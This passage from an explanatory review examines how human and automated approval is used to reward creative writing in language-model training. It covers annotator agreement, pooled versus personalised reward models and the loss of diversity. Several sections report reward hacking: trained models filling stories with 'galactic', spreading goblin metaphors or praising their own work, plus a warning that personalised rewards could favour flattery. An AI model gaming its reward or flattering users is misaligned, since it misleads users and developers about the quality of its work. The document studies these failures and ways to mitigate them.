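Suppose two annotators give one story a 3 and another a 1, and the third annotator gives the reverse scores. Two of the three prefer the same story, so the pair passes the first test. (Without ties, at least two of three people must prefer the same story, so only pairs with ties can fail this test.) But the average scores are 2.33 and 1.67, a gap of less than a point. If Ying and colleagues compared averages, they would have discarded the pair.

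The filter therefore removes many of the pairs on which annotators hold strong, opposite opinions. The remaining pairs differ mainly in ways that the trained annotators agreed about, and most of the models missed those differences, so their low scores are hard to blame on differences in taste. But even a perfect score would show only that a model had learned shared taste, which predicts any one reader's preferences only to a limited extent.

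A perfect score may not be possible, because the averages of three noisy scores can differ widely between two texts by chance. If the annotators agreed no better than Singh and colleagues' volunteers did about craft, the average of three scores would have a reliability of about 0.47. If three new annotators then scored the same texts, a one-point gap would shrink to about half a point on average. Trained annotators probably agreed more than the volunteers did, but Ying and colleagues give no figure.

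### Agreement that comes from training

The annotators took an eight-hour course before scoring anything. They learned the scoring rules, practised on 50 examples with agreed answers, discussed their disagreements as a group, and then did a final exercise that measured their agreement. The rules include fairly specific judgments. For example, needlessly technical words, such as "quantum" in a text that isn't about science, count as a sign of formulaic writing, and stories that show events are preferred to stories that tell them.

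Such training can create agreement without changing anyone's taste. Two annotators who both mark down a story for using "quantum" agree because they learned the same rule, even if one of them enjoyed the story. Training may also make people read more carefully, which reduces noise and brings out tastes they already shared. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the annotators score some texts twice before the course and twice after, and by asking which ones they would choose to read.

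### Throwing out the disagreements

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a stricter filter to build a test of whether reward models make choices for the same reasons as people. Three annotators labelled each of 350 creative-writing samples, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. If the annotators were choosing between two texts, and any split counted as disagreement, then pairs of annotators agreed on average on about 73 percent of the original samples, a kappa of roughly 0.46 if both choices were equally common. Wang and colleagues call the remaining samples high-quality, which treats disagreement as a defect in the data.

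Unanimity among three people is also weak evidence that readers in general agree. If 60 percent of readers prefer one story and 40 percent prefer the other, three random readers will all make the same choice 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). So the filter discards many divisive samples but keeps others, and labels those as if everyone agreed.

Their main finding is that a model can choose the right text for the wrong reasons. In an example about advertising slogans, people preferred one response because the other left out the product's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same choice, but it cited the response's emojis and labels as strengths and mentioned neither fault. In a test drawn from general conversation, coding, science and multilingual tasks, the best of 19 models gave only about 40 percent of the reasons people gave. A reward model that has learned to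 choose for the wrong reasons can do well on a benchmark and still reward the wrong things when it is used to train another model.

### Reddit votes as labels

Developers can avoid hiring annotators by using votes that people have already cast. LitBench, which Fein, Russo and colleagues published in 2025, uses Reddit users' upvotes to decide which of two pieces of creative writing is better. Ying and colleagues object that votes mix preference with popularity and timing, since a story that more people see can collect more votes.

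Votes also hide disagreement completely. A net score of 200 could come from 200 votes in favour and none against, or from 1,000 in favour and 800 against. Like Goodreads ratings, the votes come from people who chose what to read. But Reddit users read for pleasure and haven't been taught a scoring guide, so their votes are biased in different ways from trained annotators' scores. A reward model that predicted both would therefore be more convincing than one that predicted only one of them.

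### Judges that see every pair twice

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven general language models on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They showed each pair in both orders, which gives something close to a retest. The models' average accuracy was 57.7 percent without a scoring guide and 57.8 percent with one.

Several models often reversed their choice when the order of the two texts changed. GPT-4o-mini did so on 79 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62 percent and GPT-5.2 on 46 percent, but Kimi-K2.6 on only 11 percent. A model that reverses its choice is right once and wrong once, which pulls its accuracy towards 50 percent. If there were no ties or failed answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall accuracy of 58 percent implies that it was right on about 72 percent of the pairs where its choice stayed the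 same, compared with only about 57 percent for Kimi-K2.6. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors therefore came from reversals, while most of Kimi-K2.6's came from consistent choices that differed from the annotators'.

Singh and colleagues also scored their stories with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which are newer than GPT-5.2. Across the five criteria, these scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.63 with the average of the three volunteers' scores, which is high given how noisy those averages are.

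A language model did much worse at matching individual people. In a separate test of 30 pairs of stories, each judged by one person, the model agreed with that person 63 percent of the time about which story followed the instructions better, but only 40 percent of the time about which was better written (weighted kappa 0.08). Thirty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but you would expect a gap in this direction if the models had learned mostly shared taste.

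### Twenty-five annotators per text

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues kept the disagreement between raters and collected enough judgments to measure it. They chose 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a motto for a self-help page. Twenty-five people rated each of 15 responses per prompt from 1 to 5, and 25 compared each of 10 pairs per prompt, for 31,250 judgments in all. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the paper's better-known claim that different models write very similar things, but the three results it examines do not include these human judgments.

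Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is highest when people spread their answers evenly over all the options. Many pairs of responses had high entropy, so people often disagreed about which was better. But entropy ignores how far apart the answers are. If half of the annotators give a poem a 1 and half give it a 5, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as if they had split evenly between 3 and 4. If they spread evenly over all five scores, it is 2.3 bits. Choosing the responses with the highest entropy can miss a poem that people either love or hate.

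Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average ratings with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the perplexity of 56 language models, which measures how poorly each model predicts a text. The correlations were substantially lower for responses that people liked about equally than for the full set, and lower for those they disagreed about most. They conclude that the models are poorly calibrated where tastes differ.

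Some of this drop would happen even if the models were equally accurate on every response, because correlations shrink when the items are more alike, as with competition wines. If a reward model's scores correlate at 0.33 with the average ratings, selecting responses whose averages are half as spread out lowers the correlation to about 0.17, with no change in the model's errors. Choosing responses of similar quality narrows the spread by design. Choosing those with the highest entropy probably narrows it too, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3. The most extreme of these groups also had only 15 responses, 2 percent of the 750.

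The test also can't show whether reward models fail to predict private taste, because it compares them only with averages. Its practical lesson is that if annotators like two responses equally on average but a reward model scores one higher, training pushes the language model towards that one.

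## Training on pooled approval, and the alternatives to it

Training uses a reward model's scores to change a language model's writing in many small steps. In most recent experiments, the language model writes several stories for the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. Training then makes stories that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

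The three invented stories from earlier show what this does over time. When 60 percent of readers loved the experimental story and 40 percent disliked it, the reward model gave the dull story 0, the experimental one 1.24 and the pleasant one 1.55. A group with one of each averages 0.93, so at first training makes the pleasant and experimental stories more common and the dull one less common. Once dull stories are rare, a group split evenly between the other two averages about 1.40. The experimental story now scores below average, so training starts to make it less common too, although most readers prefer it.

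*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that this kind of training greatly overrepresents the majority when people's preferences conflict. Take two versions of a story, A and B. If the reward model is accurate, the gap between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the shares of readers who prefer each. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, full optimisation gives

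odds of writing A rather than B = starting odds × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, if 60 percent of readers prefer A, the model ends up writing A 98 percent of the time. With a β of 0.01, a 52 percent majority is enough to raise that to more than 99.9 percent. The effect is weaker if training stops before the optimum.

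Under this formula, training suppresses B whether the minority loved it or chose it carelessly, so it treats private taste as if it were noise. The proof covers any split in the choices, but the claim that much of the split over fiction is private taste is an inference from the agreement studies. The evidence that disagreement reflects private taste is stronger for paintings and jokes, which the same people judged repeatedly, than for AI-written stories.

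### Features that the reward model overrates

Experiments show more directly that training exaggerates whatever a reward model overrates. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with the reward model from LitBench, the dataset built on Reddit votes. At each of 200 steps, Qwen wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. The reward model's scores kept rising, but scores on a separate benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8.

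By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's written reasoning also changed, although the reward model didn't score it. The share of reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1 to 59 percent.

Reddit voters may mildly like space stories, or the reward model may have learned a coincidence in the votes. The experiment doesn't show which, but liking some space stories doesn't mean wanting every story to be about space. Voters also judge each story separately, so their votes can't show whether they would object to a hundred space stories in a row. Baldo and colleagues make a similar point about a counselling model they trained, which came to start about 60 percent of its replies with "Okay", although starting a single reply that way is harmless.

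The fall in writing quality still needs confirmation from human readers because EQ-Bench uses a language model as its judge, but the spread of "galactic" doesn't depend on any judge.

Correcting the reward model's known mistakes did not solve the problem. In the counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues supplemented the original 30,000 or so comparisons with about 15,000 more aimed at the habits they had found. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before, and the language model learned to exploit it in mostly different ways.

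Their own method, Dynalize, looks for new habits during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 of the latest outputs and can propose a penalty for a feature that the reward model seems to score highly. Each active penalty that a story triggers lowers its reward by half a point. With these penalties, the story model's benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5, above the best score reached without them.

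Length and self-praise can grow in the same way. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compares two models trained from the same starting point. The one trained with a conventional reward model wrote responses 45 percent longer, with about seven times as much text explaining or praising its own work. If the length figures include that text, it accounts for about three fifths of the difference in length. The other model was trained with a reward model that writes out its reasoning, but also with a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

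OpenAI had a similar problem in ChatGPT. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A reward for the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, which is nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread these metaphors to other modes.

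OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* that it retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and staff noticed goblins in that model too.

### Prose that pleases automated judges

Some developers use a general language model instead of a reward model to judge the stories. Such judges can overrate ornate prose. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that Christoph Heilig, a German researcher, found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to pseudo-literary nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. Heilig did not test how models write after training, but training against such a judge would reward ornate nonsense.

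In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to satisfy a judge that scored each story against a fixed rubric, or list of criteria. The training score climbed almost to its maximum. In separate comparisons with the original model's stories, the trained model did somewhat better at first and then stopped improving. Its stories repeated phrases more than the original model's did, and a few contained stray symbols, including one with a string of them in its opening sentence.

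The researchers also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Over 200 training steps, the models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined. Training too long on even a sensible criterion can therefore make stories worse. Another language model, GPT-5.2, was the judge in most of the study's automated tests, so these results depend partly on its preferences.

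Automated judges can still be useful. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on a language model's pass-or-fail verdicts generally did better than those trained on a conventional reward model. On three evaluation measures, 92 to 97 percent of their outputs counted as excellent.

### How much variety is lost

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of responses from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. They had each model write 16 responses to every prompt and estimated how many were effectively different in meaning. For creative-writing prompts, the figure fell from 6.9 in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, to about 2.6 in the finished assistants, even though the assistants used a wider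 vocabulary.

A language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. A third kind of Olmo model, which went straight from the base version to reinforcement learning on other tasks, kept nearly all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. So some of the lost variety was probably bad stories.

Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, and this can reduce variety more than preference training does. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, imitation removed 62 percent of the base model's variety in one line of Olmo models, and preference training removed another 4 percentage points. In a second line, imitation removed 38 percent and preference training another 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since the first line had imitated only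 two other models. Some of the second line's preference data came from GPT models' judgments, so human taste can't explain all of that line's loss of variety.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of variety is lost. They cut off human stories partway through, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, and had four versions of a larger Olmo model continue them. The table compares the original endings with continuations from the base model and the finished model.

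| *New Yorker* stories | Human authors | Base model | Finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of movement between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

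Comparing the model's intermediate versions helps to isolate the effect of preference training. Variation in style fell to 84% of the human level after the imitation stage, and preference training then cut it to 49%. The finished model also wrote in almost the same style whether it continued a *New Yorker* story or one from a self-publishing website, although the human authors' styles differed greatly.

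Li and colleagues' own figures don't support their argument that the finished model's emotional tone is further from human writing than the base model's was. The base model had 27 percentage points more conflict than human writing and the finished one had 12.5 points less, and the gap for surprise also shrank. The evidence is stronger for a loss of variety than for a worse emotional balance. The researchers had no readers judge the stories and don't claim to know which part of training caused the change.

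Variety can shrink across many people's work as well as within one model's. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) cites research in which AI help made individual writers' texts seem more creative but also made them more similar to each other, which a reader who sees only one of them can't notice.

### Rewards fitted to one reader

The most direct way to reward private taste is to learn what each reader likes. Higashi's models for pictures and jokes usually needed only 10 to 20 of a person's judgments to predict that person's taste better than the average judgment did, and the gain was largest for art.

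*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) applies a similar method to stories, fitting a separate model to each reader. Each model represents texts by measurable features and learns from pairs of texts which differences in those features go with that reader's preferences. The main difficulty is that many readers have judged only a few texts. Ten rated stories yield up to 45 pairs, but all of them come from the same ten ratings, so they contain less information than 45 independent comparisons would.

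*PREFINE* (2025) puts a reader's taste into words instead. A language model sees the reader's past choices between story plots and, for each aspect of a story, writes three to five criteria that this reader probably cares about. A simulated critic then uses these criteria to give feedback on new drafts. Readers could check and correct a list of criteria more easily than a set of numerical weights. But people can't always say why they like a story, and a language model may invent a plausible reason for a choice that was mostly random.

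Collecting the judgments takes time. In the study by Hayashi and colleagues, each person spent about 15 hours answering ten questions about each of some 650 images and video clips. Stories take longer to judge than pictures. At 250 words a minute, reading twenty stories of 1,000 words takes 80 minutes, and most people won't do that before using a writing tool. A developer could instead learn from what users choose or abandon during ordinary use, but those choices are noisier than careful ratings.

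### Predicting how far readers will disagree

A reward model could predict how widely readers' opinions of a story will vary, as well as their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed such a method, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), single scores also ignore uncertainty about people's preferences, so training can exploit texts for which the reward model is confident but wrong. Predicting the spread of opinions could make training more cautious about those texts.

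For creative writing, a developer might want to protect divisive stories instead of avoiding them. Suppose the reward is the average score from the 40 percent of readers who like a story most. The experimental story that 40 percent give 10 and the rest give 3 would then beat the pleasant one by 10 to 6, instead of narrowly losing to it. But this rule helps only if the story's admirers can find it and everyone else can avoid it, and the spread of scores doesn't show who the admirers are.

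The data would also be expensive to collect. One anonymous choice per pair can't distinguish firm disagreement from indecision, so developers would need many ratings of each text and some repeat ratings by the same people. Even with 25 ratings per response, as in the Artificial Hivemind study, an estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 14 percent. Noise also increases the spread of ratings. Among the women in Vienna who rated paintings according to their own taste, noise made up about a third of the combined variance from private taste and noise. A reward for divisiveness would therefore partly favour texts that people find hard to judge consistently.

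The case for using predicted spread in fiction is still mainly theoretical.

### Separate rewards for groups of readers

Using a separate reward for each group of readers is a compromise between one reward for everyone and one for each person. A developer sorts readers by what they like, trains a reward model on each group's choices, and gives new readers the version for the group they resemble. Each model then has far more data than any one reader could provide. In the coffee experiment described earlier, taking account of people's groups improved the outcome for the worst-off group.

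*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a study of personalised models, comes close to this for stories. In it, a judge compares stories while following a written description of a particular kind of reader. The literary editor, for example, prefers restraint and concrete images, marks down clichés and melodrama, and gives no credit for length alone. Such descriptions are easy to produce and inspect, but they describe imagined readers, whose tastes may be neater than those of real people who enjoy literary fiction.

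Real readers may not fall into clear groups. In Higashi's largest art dataset, preferences for abstract or figurative work varied continuously, and that dimension accounted for 64 percent of the variation in people's weights. Splitting a bell curve at its average captures 2/π of its variance, which is also about 64 percent. Two groups divided along this dimension would capture about 41 percent of the variation in weights (0.64 × 0.64). That is useful, but people on either side of the dividing line and close to it would resemble each other more than the rest of their own group. The gain would also be smaller among the raters in Japan, whose preferences differed less.

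OpenAI's faulty reward applied to one personality, but the goblin habit spread to other modes. Separate rewards don't keep styles separate if developers use one version's output to train the next.

### Expert panels and written rubrics

Experts tend to agree more than lay readers do, but they can't read everything a model writes during training. Baldo and colleagues' 200 training steps produced about 102,000 stories. Experts can instead judge a sample to train a reward model, or help write a rubric for an automated judge.

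Rubric Curriculum RL is designed to prevent the problems that Motwani and colleagues saw with a fixed rubric. The model writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion. A story's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, the last of which is originality. The newest criterion always gets half of the weight, so the reward changes before the model has exploited it for long.

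Three professional annotators then compared 500 of the trained model's stories with the original model's, without knowing which model had written which. On average, they preferred the trained model's story 70.5 percent of the time. The rate was lowest for coherence, at 61.5 percent, and was 66.1 percent for how interesting and original the stories were. The researchers found no sign that the annotators simply favoured longer stories.

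Pairs of annotators agreed on which story was better 76.8 to 84.8 percent of the time, against a little under 60 percent expected by chance. All three agreed on 70.8 percent of the stories, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.548. This is higher than most agreement figures for creative writing, but the annotators were comparing a small model with an improved version of itself. They would probably agree less about two good stories, which differ less in quality. They also judged each pair of stories only once, so the remaining disagreement could be private taste or noise.

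The experiment shows that training with a written rubric and an automated judge can produce stories that most experts prefer. It doesn't test expert approval as a reward, because the annotators' choices weren't used in training, and it doesn't compare pooled approval with individual rewards.

GPT-5.2's judgments give some idea of which parts of the method matter. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose each trained model's stories over the original model's on FictionBench, a set of story prompts.

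| Reward | Fixed rubric | Criteria added gradually |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons between stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

On this test, most of the gain came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Adding the criteria in a random order worked about as well or better. The gain was smaller with other judges. On a different benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories 59.2 percent of the time, but when it scored stories individually, the trained model's averaged 40.0 and the original model's 40.8.

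The gradual rubric also kept 93 percent of the initial randomness in the model's word choice, compared with 73 percent for the fixed rubric with individual scores. More randomness in word choice doesn't necessarily mean more varied plots or styles, since the finished Olmo models had a wider vocabulary but wrote more similar stories.

The method needs no human judgments during training, but it needs many automated ones. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons for a single prompt. Someone must also choose the criteria. Motwani and colleagues' list includes "show, don't tell" and subtle themes. These criteria would count against a fable with a stated moral, even for readers who love fables. Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its authors thought to write down. They also cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about AI responses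 even though they shared a rubric and had practised using it.

Researchers can also collect experts' reasons along with their choices. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that earned credit only when it picked the text people preferred and gave reasons that matched theirs. The share of human reasons it reproduced rose from 25 to 37 percent. A language model trained with it improved by 7 percent on creative-writing tasks. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also uses a reward model that gives reasons for its choices between stories. Reasons make it easier to see when a model is rewarding emojis or length, but training on one approved set of reasons leaves out readers who value something else.

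### Approval as a minimum standard

Developers could also use pooled approval only to rule out bad writing. A story that scored above some minimum would get no extra reward for scoring higher, so training would stop pushing every good story towards the most popular kind. Developers could then reward differences between the good stories or let users choose among them.

Parts of this approach already exist. *RLMR* (2025) uses one model to score writing quality and another to check whether the writing meets objective requirements, and adjusts the balance between them during training. This separates checkable faults from taste, but quality is still scored on a single scale for everyone. For the second part, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* describes DivLM, a method that first trains a model further on creative writing, then rewards sets of stories that differ from one another.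 *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning can also bring a model's variety closer to the right level.

Rewarding variety can lower approval. Motwani and colleagues added a small bonus for stories that were unlike the others in their group. The judge, GPT-5.2, then chose the trained model's stories over the original model's 60.0 percent of the time on FictionBench, down from 73.9 percent without the bonus, although the stories' scores on another benchmark rose slightly. The bonus may have made the stories worse, or made them different in ways that this judge penalized. Having a range of human readers judge the stories would help show which explanation is right.

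User choice could make up for a small loss in average approval. Suppose a viewer sees four equally popular paintings, and private taste varies as much as it did among the women in Vienna, with a standard deviation of 1.16 points on the 7-point scale. The best of four draws from a normal distribution averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing her own favourite would gain the viewer about 1.2 points. Giving a viewer the most popular of ten paintings gained only about 1.0.

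People may disagree less about stories than about abstract paintings, and reading four stories takes longer than looking at four pictures. Short summaries would save time, but readers might choose badly from them. The stories also have to differ, because a reader gains nothing from choosing between versions of the same one.

### What pooling does well

Pooled approval is easy to collect and use. Each annotator can make a single choice, one reward model serves everyone, and a new user gets a reasonable result without rating anything. Most of the alternatives also build on it. For instance, Higashi's models could learn a person's taste from so few judgments because they had already learned from thousands of other people.

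Pooling is also good at catching faults that most readers dislike. *Beyond Correctness* treats reward models' reliance on detecting errors as a failure, but that reliance also means the models are good at finding errors. Weak writing models often produce incoherent plots and ignore instructions, and fixing these faults may matter more to readers than matching their private tastes.

A reward fitted to one reader's approval would favour whatever pleases that reader at the time, which could include flattery such as agreeing with their opinions or praising their ideas. Pooling gives some protection, because flattery aimed at one person wins little approval from other readers. This follows from how the training works, but the experiments on personalised stories described here did not test it. Pooling doesn't stop a model from praising its own work, as the responses in *Writing-Zero* show.

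Personal rewards also need personal data. *PREFINE* relies on a record of what someone has read and chosen, and Hayashi and colleagues asked raters about their age, gender, nationality, education and personality. A taste profile may reveal little about some of these traits, but it can still be sensitive. The profiles that Higashi's model built from ratings of faces largely showed how much someone preferred male to female faces, and many people would not want a writing assistant to store that.
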